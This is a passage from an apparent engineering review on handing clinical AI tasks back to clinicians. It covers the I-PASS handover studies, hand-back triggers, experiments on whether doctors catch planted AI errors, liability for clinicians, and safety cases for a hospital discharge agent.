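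Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, while a spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Each hospital was compared with itself before and after the change, so other changes during the study could have contributed. But non-preventable adverse events hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were just less ill. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the five headings.

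Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals and 2,735 trainee doctors, many of them treating adults. Observers found that receivers gave a good synthesis in 83% of the handovers they watched, up from 31%. In monthly surveys, trainees reported 47% less harm from poor handovers, but they knew about the programme. Several authors hold shares in a company that offers I-PASS training, although statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

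Better handovers do not always measurably benefit patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found improvement in eight of nine quality measures, but no significant change in readmissions. *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (Keebler, Lazzara and Patzer, 2016) found benefits overall but warned that structured handovers can take longer and that omissions can persist. *Making healthcare safer IV* (Shekelle, Motala and Lawson, 2025), a review for AHRQ, concludes that I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes, though most of its data come from academic teaching hospitals.

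I-PASS gives engineers a tested model for two parts of a hand-back, the information and the confirmation. It helps less with the other four parts, because a change of shift largely determines them. Both doctors know when the handover will happen and who will take over, and the receiver can ask questions on the spot. An agent's hand-back, however, may arrive while the doctor is treating someone else.

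### Passing on the right information

The reason for the two apixaban doses may not be in either list. A doctor may have halved the dose on Monday because the patient's kidney function was poor, and told only the nurse. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap between what a computer records and what people know.

Thirteen students played a hospital-like game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients. After ten minutes the game stopped with tasks unfinished, and each student had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but no conversations, so only the student knew what a patient had asked for.

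Software split the log and the report into facts and marked each one as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict. It removed facts that later events had made out of date, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a new report from the rest. The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor. For example, a report that narrowed a patient's location from five possible rooms to two would earn 1 − 2/5, or 60%, of the credit for that location. They separately estimated how much effort wrong information would waste.

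The students' own reports saved a median of 159 units of effort and wasted 136, while the reconciled reports saved 549 and wasted 46. When the same model received the log and the student's report directly, the savings did not differ significantly from those of the reconciled reports, but the waste rose to 180. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did at least as well as the reconciliation software when given both sources directly. The remaining argument for reconciliation is that people can inspect the stored facts and conflicts.

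The finished reports did not label the sources. A doctor might see one apixaban dose and not learn that another list gives a different one. The software also largely set aside advice, which made up 35% of the students' reports on average. On a ward, such advice might include a nurse's remark that the patient gets confused in the evenings and that staff should explain her medicines to her daughter.

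*StrokeGuard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone system that labels the sources of its findings. It guides a relative through filming the face, arms and speech of someone who may be having a stroke. If filming fails, the relative can describe that part of the assessment in words, and the report for clinicians marks the finding as text-based and gives the reason. A text description can never replace a completed video result.

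That ranking makes sense for a drooping face, but copying it for medicines would be risky. A rule that always put the pharmacy record above the patient's account would leave out the ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket. A discharge agent should show the doctor both.

Yang and colleagues tested StrokeGuard with 12 people aged 20 to 39 and an actor who played an elderly relative. One group used StrokeGuard and the other used a paper form. On the researchers' own questionnaire, StrokeGuard users rated their experience 56 out of 63, while the paper group rated theirs 46. StrokeGuard users finished in 81 seconds on average, compared with 116 for the paper group. No ambulance crew or hospital doctor used the report to take over a patient, so the test cannot show whether the labels help the person who receives them.

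### Triggers outside the language model

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Healink, which answers patients' questions after they go home. The system uses fixed rules to check for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain, severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts. When a rule applies, the system sends the case straight to a clinician, and no language model writes a reply.

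Fixed rules are a sound trigger because a persuasive or oddly worded message cannot override them. But patients do not always describe an emergency in the expected terms. The woman might write that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of stomach bleeding, without mentioning blood. Guan and colleagues do not report how many emergencies the rules catch or how often harmless messages trigger them.

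The Healink study tested the system's answers to patients. A language model scored replies to 400 real questions from patients of Chinese clinics. Sixteen working doctors then rated replies to 85 questions without knowing who or what had written them. Healink's best version scored 4.93 out of 6, and the replies that doctors had originally sent scored 4.33. These ratings do not show whether an urgent message would reach anyone, or what would happen if the clinician on call did not respond.

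Another of Healink's rules could prevent a hand-back that the patient needs. The system ends the session with an explanation if she asks about a medicine that is missing from her prescription record. If she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, that rule would apply, and she might take the ibuprofen anyway. There are good reasons to stop a language model from improvising about drugs nobody prescribed, but the question still needs an answer:

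> When a patient asks about a medicine that is not in her record, the system shall not answer the question itself. It shall pass the question and her current medicines to the pharmacist on duty, and tell her when to expect a reply. If the pharmacist has not accepted the question within 30 minutes, the system shall pass it to the doctor on call.

### Proposals that expire

A system can also hand a task back by proposing an action for a clinician to approve or reject. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype gateway, software that sits between an agent and medical devices. The agent can read measurements and alarms and propose a change, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%. The gateway checks that the value is within the permitted range and that the device data are valid and recent, then holds the proposal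 for approval. The prototype cannot send instructions to a device, so even approved changes are not carried out.

Each proposal has an expiry time and is tied to the device's state when the agent made it. Nobody can approve the proposal once that state changes. The researchers ran seven scripted approval cases, and all went as intended. Two ended in approval, one in denial and three in expiry, and one was still pending.

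The same idea would be useful on the ward. Suppose the agent asks a doctor to approve 2.5 mg of apixaban based on Wednesday's kidney result, and a better result arrives on Thursday morning. The agent should withdraw the request and send a new one with both results.

The gateway's safe state is to do nothing, which is right for a test but not for every patient. If a patient urgently needs more oxygen and the proposal expires, she doesn't get it. A requirement for such a case would have to make the agent call for help well before the proposal expires.

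Gerlach and Fischer also tested five language models on 28 tasks with simulated devices, running each model three times on each task. The models passed 414 of the 420 runs. In three of the six failures, a model wrote correctly that no alarm was active but set the machine-readable alarm field to "true". If hospital software used that field as a trigger, it would call a clinician to a patient with no active alarm.

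### Which parts the studies tested

In this table, "built" means that the researchers describe the part but report no measured test of it.

| Part | Bishop and colleagues | Healink | StrokeGuard | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Assumed: time ran out | Built | Built | Tested by script: valid proposals wait for approval |
| Named recipient | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed: no check of the approver's identity |
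| Information | Tested against the true state of the game, with no reader | Not described for emergencies | Built | Tested by script, with no reader |
| Confirmation | None | Not described | Not described | Tested by script |
| Time limit | None | Not described for the clinician | Not described | Tested by script |
| Safe state | None | Partly built: no AI reply in an emergency | Built for failed recordings only | Tested by script |

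No study tested a complete hand-back, and none had a working clinician take over a case from the system. This is consistent with *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which found that most of the evidence in 557 studies of medical agents comes from public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small panels of experts.

### Taking over an unfamiliar case

The main difficulty with any hand-back is that a clinician who has not followed the case must take it over quickly. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a similar problem at night, when a doctor is responsible for more patients than usual, does not know most of them and has less supervision. Agents may make hand-backs harder. If an agent does most of the work for a discharge that used to take staff six hours to prepare, there may no longer be anyone on the staff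 who knows the patient well by the end.

It helps to choose a recipient who has met the patient, even if another doctor is free sooner. The agent could also add open differences to the list for the morning round, so that the doctor has heard of the problem before it becomes urgent. The message itself should start with the decision:

> Should she take 5 mg or 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day at home? Your decision is needed by 13:00. The family doctor's list from 3 March has 5 mg. Monday's ward chart has 2.5 mg, with no reason recorded. Her latest kidney result, from Wednesday, is better than Monday's. All other medicines have been compared, with no differences found. The discharge summary and the tablets to take home are not done. Until you decide, the summary stays in draft and the ward chart stays at 2.5 mg.

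"No reason recorded" is useful because it prompts the doctor to ask the nurse. The message leaves out a recommended dose to reduce the risk of automation bias. It also leaves out most of the patient's history, which the doctor can open if necessary. Bishop and colleagues found that reports limited to outstanding tasks saved about as much effort as exhaustive ones and conveyed roughly 70% more useful information per word or word fragment. Their study involved no readers, so it supports short messages only indirectly.

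### Too often or too late

To find the latest safe time for a hand-back, engineers can work backwards from the moment the patient leaves. Assume that each of two doctors has 30 minutes to accept, that the decision takes up to an hour because someone has to ring the family doctor, and that the pharmacy needs an hour to prepare the tablets:

14:00 − 30 min − 30 min − 60 min − 60 min = 11:00

A hand-back at 13:00 would be too late even if the first doctor accepted it at once. But an agent that hands everything back as early as possible can interrupt doctors about tasks that other staff would soon have settled. Suppose 20 medicine differences are open on the ward at 08:00, and the pharmacist's usual round settles 14 of them by 10:30. If each hand-back interrupts a doctor for four minutes, handing back all 20 at 08:00 would take 80 minutes of doctors' time, while waiting until 11:00 and handing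 back the remaining six would take 24.

Unnecessary hand-backs may do more harm by making doctors less attentive than by taking up their time. Doctors who find that most hand-backs would have resolved themselves will probably start accepting them unread, and then miss one that matters. Guan and colleagues report that doctors in their clinics already handle 40 to 60 follow-up questions per shift. None of the four prototype studies measured how many hand-backs clinicians can handle before their attention suffers, so a hospital would have to measure this during a trial.

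Some differences should not wait until 11:00. A simple rule is to interrupt a doctor immediately when

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that waiting will lead to an error, H is the harm from that error and C is the burden of the interruption, with H and C in the same units. Suppose an interruption takes four minutes, and the hospital would spend 20 minutes of a doctor's time to prevent a wrong vitamin dose but 2,000 minutes for a blood thinner. The agent should then interrupt at once only if p is above 20% for the vitamin, or above 0.2% for the blood thinner. A single confidence threshold for all medicines would therefore be a mistake, although the calculation is crude because p may be little more than a guess and C rises with every needless interruption.

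### Measures for a requirement

These measures would let a hospital write hand-back requirements with definite results. The limits are only examples.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acceptance | Time from the first offer until a clinician accepts | 95% within 30 minutes, counting unanswered hand-backs as failures |
| Time to decision | Time from the first offer until a clinician records a decision | 95% before the deadline in the message |
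| Omitted facts | Clinicians list the necessary facts for each test case, and testers count those missing | At most 5%, and never a dose, allergy or deadline |
| Wrong facts | Testers compare the message with the source records | No wrong dose, patient or date |
| Understanding | A clinician new to the case reads for two minutes, then states the decision, the options and the deadline | 95% correct |
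| Missed triggers | Testers insert cases that require a hand-back, in varied wording | None missed among 300 emergencies |
| Needless hand-backs | Recipients mark those that required nothing from them | At most one in four, and at most three per doctor per shift |

Several of these measures are misleading on their own. If doctors accept nine hand-backs within five minutes and never answer the tenth, the average time to acceptance looks excellent because it excludes the unanswered one. Doctors can also press "accept" and carry on with something else, so the hospital should also measure time to decision. An agent can eliminate needless hand-backs by never handing anything back, so a limit on needless hand-backs makes sense only alongside the limit on missed triggers. Even if the rules catch all 300 test emergencies, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1%.

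Omitted and wrong facts should be counted separately because they cause different problems. A doctor who sees that a kidney result is missing can look it up, but she has little reason to check a wrong one. For their game, Bishop and colleagues assumed that acting on false information is about three times as bad as lacking it. A hospital would need to choose its own figure.

Software logs can show how long doctors take to accept a task, but checking whether they understand it requires testing with doctors. A hospital could give them fictional discharge cases with disputed medicines, some with a bare alert and others with a complete hand-back, and compare how long they take and how many choose the wrong dose. The doctors should be new to the patients and have other work at the same time, as they would on the ward.

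## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Most of the designs so far, including Arora and colleagues' discharge agent, rely on a clinician's approval. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice wrong output by planting errors in AI advice and recording what clinicians do with it.

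### Doctors trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written vignettes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The recommendations were error-free for 22 of the doctors, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six for the other 22.

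Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers. They looked at the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

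These averages probably understate the effect of the faulty advice, because the second group still had good advice for three of their six patients. If both groups did equally well on those three, scores on the other three would have been about 28 points lower in the second group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger still.

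The trial had no group without AI, so some of the fall in scores may have a cause other than bad advice. Doctors who ignored ChatGPT would tend to score lower than doctors who were given the right answer, even if nothing had misled them. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, since everyone took it. It does show that a hospital can't rely on 20 hours of training to keep bad advice from affecting doctors.

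### A warning signal

The same team then tried to reduce the problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice contained errors in three of the six vignettes for every doctor, but one group also saw a two-part warning. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second showed a rating of the advice for that particular patient, as a number and a traffic light, averaged across three language models from different families.

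According to Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the light is red if the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average confidence of 70% would turn the light red and 95% would turn it orange.

Doctors who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A hospital might not consider a gain of 1.4 points worth the effort, while a gain of 13.9 points would be about as large as the whole fall in the 2025 trial. However, the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and one result can't simply be subtracted from the other.

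The doctors saw both parts of the warning together, so the trial cannot show which part worked. The traffic light may also work less well on a ward, because the researchers planted the errors in the trial, which gave the three other models a fair chance of disagreeing with them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar data may make the same one, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that wants to use such a signal should first test it on errors the model made without prompting.

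### Intensive care doctors and unsafe doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report more reassuring results. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice themselves, and for two of the six patients they recommended an unsafe, extreme dose. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

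The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The study's summary gives 92%, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose. That is plausible, but doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice, so not every request was a sign that they had spotted the danger.

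The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, but also about 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%). They may often have had good reasons to stop the safe ones, because there is no agreed best dose in sepsis and their own prescriptions varied widely. But the same caution would be hard to sustain with an AI that was seldom wrong. If 20 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who stopped recommendations at the same rates would stop 17 of the unsafe ones and 284 safe ones.

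Conditions in the simulation made errors easier to catch than they would be on many wards. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. They also had to answer a direct question about stopping it. The nurse followed a script that argued for the AI, to try to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe dose. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the dose then let it through.

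Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior ones, 79% against 83%, but the difference could easily be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience mattered much more. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

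### Evidence that doctors can improve on bad advice

A larger experiment supports a more optimistic view. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used an AI system that did better than the original doctors across 6,928 past patients but significantly worse in complex cases. They gave 228 American critical care doctors six of these complex decisions. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

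These doctors clearly did not just follow the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that poor recommendations prompted the doctors to reconsider their own assessment. But the comparison is with a doctor who always follows the advice, which is a low standard, and the doctors still missed the best treatment in more than 40% of decisions.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care. Researchers tried to tell notes that doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and did little better than chance. This makes it unlikely that doctors were copying the chatbot's text on a large scale. But nobody planted errors, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

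### Reviewing a finished draft

With a discharge agent, clinicians would mostly be approving text they didn't write, which is different from diagnosing a patient with advice available. The closest experiment to this is by Biro and colleagues. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions.

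*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (Epocrates, 2025) describes a study in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately. Even so, 75% considered the drafts safe. The study is small, but it is a reason to worry about any specification whose only safeguard against such errors is that "a clinician reviews the draft".

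Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. If both figures cover the same notes, checking cut the error rate by about 88%. It may have worked so well because errors were too common for anyone to assume that a draft was clean, or because a misheard word is visible on the page. According to the same paper, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. The ibuprofen missing from the discharge summary of the woman with pneumonia is an error of this kind.

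### Do explanations help?

Developers often hope that clinicians who can see the reason for an AI's recommendation will notice when that reason is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not.

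With a standard model and its explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, it fell by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent this drop, even though they showed clinicians evidence of the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

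The intensive care simulation offers a possible reason. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

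Other studies also found little benefit from explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice with a simple explanation influenced 86 intensive care doctors no more than the advice alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

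Better explanations may help more. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations readers can verify help them check the evidence in chest X-rays. For a discharge agent, this would mean linking each dose in the draft to the entry it came from, so that a doctor can compare them. But "the system shall explain its recommendations" is a poor safety requirement on its own, because a developer can satisfy it without helping anyone catch errors. The test should be whether clinicians catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

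### How many errors get through

Suppose a share e of an agent's discharge drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch and correct a share c of those. The share of discharges that go out with a serious error is then

e × (1 − c)

The experiments provide estimates of c but not of e, because the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. The Qazi trials included three errors in six vignettes by design, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT errs, let alone a newer model. A hospital has to measure e on its own drafts.

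For illustration, assume 1,000 discharges and an error rate of either 5% or 1%.

| Share caught (c) | Where the figure comes from | Get through if 50 drafts are faulty | Get through if 10 are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Drafted replies to patients | 35 | 7 |
| 83% | Unsafe sepsis doses | 8 or 9 | About 2 |
| 88% | Speech recognition notes | 6 | About 1 |

The catch rates come from different tasks, so the table shows only how much the number of missed errors depends on c. If 50 drafts were faulty and clinicians caught 30% of them rather than the 88% the hospital had assumed, it would send home 35 patients with a serious error instead of the expected six.

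The columns also depend on the doubtful assumption that c stays the same when the AI improves. AHRQ warns that if a model rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur, which psychologists call vigilance decrement. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also regard clinicians' vigilance as an unreliable safeguard and look for designs that would support it.

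The effort of checking adds to the problem, because each error takes longer to find when errors are rare. At five minutes per draft, reviewing 1,000 drafts takes about 83 hours. If 50 are faulty and doctors catch 40, they spend roughly two hours per faulty draft caught. If only five are faulty and they catch four, that rises to about 21 hours. A doctor who has not seen a serious error for months has an understandable reason to skim, and her manager has a reason to give her less time for checking.

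The catch rate c can fall even when doctors remain just as careful. Suppose 40 of the 50 faulty drafts contain obvious errors, of which doctors catch 90%, and ten contain subtle ones, of which they catch 40%. They catch 36 + 4 = 40, or 80%. If a new version of the agent stops making the obvious errors, only the ten subtle ones remain, and c drops to 40%. Patients are still better off, because six errors get through instead of ten, but using the old 80% in the safety argument would give an estimate of two.

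A more accurate AI could leave patients worse off if it made clinicians complacent. If faulty drafts fell from 50 to 20 but clinicians caught only 30% of them instead of 80%, the number of missed errors would rise from 10 to 14.

None of the planted-error studies tested rare errors. The share of faulty advice was 22% for the message drafts, 30% for the mammograms after the first ten, 33% in the intensive care simulation and 50% in the vignettes where doctors received planted errors. The catch rate could therefore be lower on a ward, where errors may be rarer. It could also be higher, since a doctor who knows the patient can ask what medicines she takes, and may try harder when a mistake would hurt someone. Vignettes cannot show which is true, because they contain only what the researchers wrote down and nobody comes to harm.

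### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

If reviewers miss errors this often, it matters who is held responsible for the errors they miss. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician's position to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a component. In the usual design, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician either accepts it or makes her own decision. She may then bear the legal liability for a system she did not build and cannot fully understand.

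Their example is a tool that recommends when a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The clinician may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation makes her doubt her own judgement. They compare this to self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful. A doctor is in a similar position when a hospital agent hands back a discharge as the patient's taxi arrives.

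Their legal argument concerns England and Wales. A patient who sues the developer has to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is difficult and expensive with an opaque model. The relevant law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Suing the clinician for negligence is easier. The clinician's employer usually pays, but in the standard claim only because a court has found the clinician at fault. Lawton, who describes himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests, is a doctor and heads clinical AI at an NHS trust.

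Lawton and colleagues propose designs that give the clinician more to do than accept or reject a recommendation. The AI might predict the outcome of each treatment, such as the patient's risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, but make no recommendation. A more advanced system might join a conversation with the patient and the clinician. In both designs the clinician makes the final decision but understands it better. They want product liability law to cover defective AI advice properly, so that developers bear some of the cost. They also discuss other scholars' proposal for insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and developers.

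Some of the same researchers later tested such designs. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) describe mock consultations about insulin and caesarean sections between real clinicians and actors playing patients. The consultations covered six ways of working, ranging from no AI to a chatbot. Clinicians generally preferred a tool that gave them relevant information without a recommendation. The white paper advises hospitals to use only tools of this kind until product liability law changes.

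Clinicians' preferences are a good reason to take that advice seriously, but they do not show that patients would receive better treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues also tested less prescriptive advice, and the doctors who received it chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw simple recommendations. This was one experiment on one kind of decision, but a hospital that removes recommendations to protect its staff should still check that their decisions do not get worse.

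There is a strong case for keeping the clinician responsible. She can examine the patient, learn what the patient wants and step in before harm occurs, which a developer cannot do. Under present law, removing her liability would also leave an injured patient with only the harder claim against the developer. And if nobody on the ward had to answer for a discharge summary, staff would have even less reason to read it. Lawton and colleagues argue in their 2025 white paper that liability should depend on who has control and that developers should share it, but they do not ask for clinicians to be exempt.

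Dental Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) goes further and calls for strict liability, under which a patient would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Dental Protection defends dentists against claims, so it has an interest in the outcome. It notes that a revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product, but that Great Britain does not have to follow the directive.

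A requirements engineer can't reform the law but can specify a fair division of work. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for a check if she had the time, information and authority to carry it out. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), a scholar named Price similarly proposes that, in the short term, hospitals and regulators give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and support. The statement "The clinician remains responsible for reviewing all output" does the opposite, because it assigns her an unlimited task without the means to complete it.

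### Writing an oversight requirement that can fail

A specification that depends on a clinician's check should state the assumed catch rate, the time she will have to check, and how the hospital will measure both. An engineer might begin with these assumptions for a discharge agent, using the numbers only as examples.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | At most 2%, or 20 in 1,000 |
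| Errors that clinicians catch | At least 80% |
| Errors that get through | At most 4 in 1,000 discharges |
| Time for each review | Six minutes |
| Workload | At most 20 drafts per clinician per day, which is two hours of reviewing |

The hospital can then test the catch rate before release:

> Fifty clinicians from the wards that will use the agent shall each review 20 fictional discharge drafts during a normal working day, with six minutes for each draft. Two of each clinician's drafts shall contain one serious error each. Half of the errors shall be omissions. The clinicians shall correct at least 88 of the 100 errors, including at least 40 of the 50 omissions. They shall reject or wrongly change no more than 5% of the correct drafts.

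The pass mark is 88 because chance affects the result. If clinicians correct 88 errors out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between about 80% and 93%. A result of 80 could come from a true rate of little more than 70%. These estimates are slightly optimistic, because errors reviewed by the same person are not independent. The limit on objections to correct drafts prevents clinicians from passing by objecting to everything, and the separate limit on omissions prevents good results on wrong doses from hiding poor ones on missing medicines.

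One faulty draft in ten is still five times the assumed rate of 2%. At 2%, the hospital would need 5,000 drafts and 500 hours of clinicians' time to include 100 errors. Few hospitals would pay for that, so they will have to test with an unrealistically high error rate and then measure what happens in use. It would also help to vary the AI's performance. Ohio State University describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together when the technology performs well, moderately and poorly.

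After release, the hospital can estimate the catch rate from ordinary work. Suppose clinicians correct serious errors in 14 of 1,000 drafts, and a pharmacist then checks 200 of the approved summaries, chosen at random, against the records and with the patients. If she finds serious errors in two, about ten in 1,000 are getting through. The drafts then contained about 24 errors, of which clinicians caught 14:

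c = 14 / (14 + 10) ≈ 58%

This is well below the assumed 80%, but two errors are too few to be sure. About 1 to 36 in 1,000 could be getting through, which would put the catch rate between about 28% and 92%. The hospital should correct the two faulty summaries straight away and audit more before drawing a conclusion.

The specification also has to set out what the hospital will do if the catch rate is too low. Telling clinicians to be more careful is unlikely to be enough, because the doctors in both Qazi trials had taken courses on this. The hospital could give them more time, have separate software compare each draft with the medicines records, or restrict the agent to simpler discharges. It could also require a lower error rate from the developer, but it would then have to measure the catch rate again, because the remaining errors may be harder to see.

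In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some medical AI as independent tools that do not need constant supervision. An engineer can represent this by setting c to zero. Keeping errors at 4 in 1,000 would then require that at most 0.4% of the drafts themselves contain a serious error. To be reasonably confident of that, a hospital would need to check about 750 drafts and find no serious errors.

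## Worked safety cases for clinical AI

A hospital that knows how often its agent makes serious errors, and how many of them clinicians catch, still needs an explanation of why those figures make the agent safe enough to use. This explanation usually takes the form of a safety case. Few safety cases for clinical AI have been published, and the most detailed concern sepsis rather than discharge.

### How the parts fit together

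A safety case makes a main claim about a system in a particular setting. Its authors divide this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the main one, and the context states the conditions under which all of this holds. A short safety case for the discharge agent might read:

The main claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for drafting medicines lists at discharge on this hospital's adult medical wards, meaning that at most 4 in 1,000 patients go home with a serious error in their list. Clinicians have six minutes to review each draft, and the agent cannot send a summary. An error reaches a patient only if the agent makes it and the clinician misses it, so two smaller claims are enough to support the main one. The first is that at most 2% of drafts contain a serious error. As evidence, pharmacists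 checked 1,000 drafts and found 11 serious errors. The second is that clinicians correct at least 80% of serious errors. In a test, 50 clinicians corrected 90 of 100 planted errors.

Anyone who disagrees with the safety case can now identify which part is wrong, such as the evidence for claim 2. The test planted an error in one draft in ten, but only about one in 90 is faulty on the ward, and clinicians may be less alert when errors are rare. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than claim 2. If an audit after release shows that clinicians catch only 58% of errors, claim 2 is false. At the error rate that claim 1 allows, about 8 in 1,000 patients would then go home with a serious error, which is twice the limit.

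The argument also rests on the false assumption that every harm begins with an error in a draft, so it doesn't cover a patient who goes home without a list because the agent never finished one.

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) explains the symbols. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. A rhombus explains how the engineers divided a claim, and a circle points to evidence. A diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet, so readers can quickly see how much of the case is missing.

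### How the practice reached medicine

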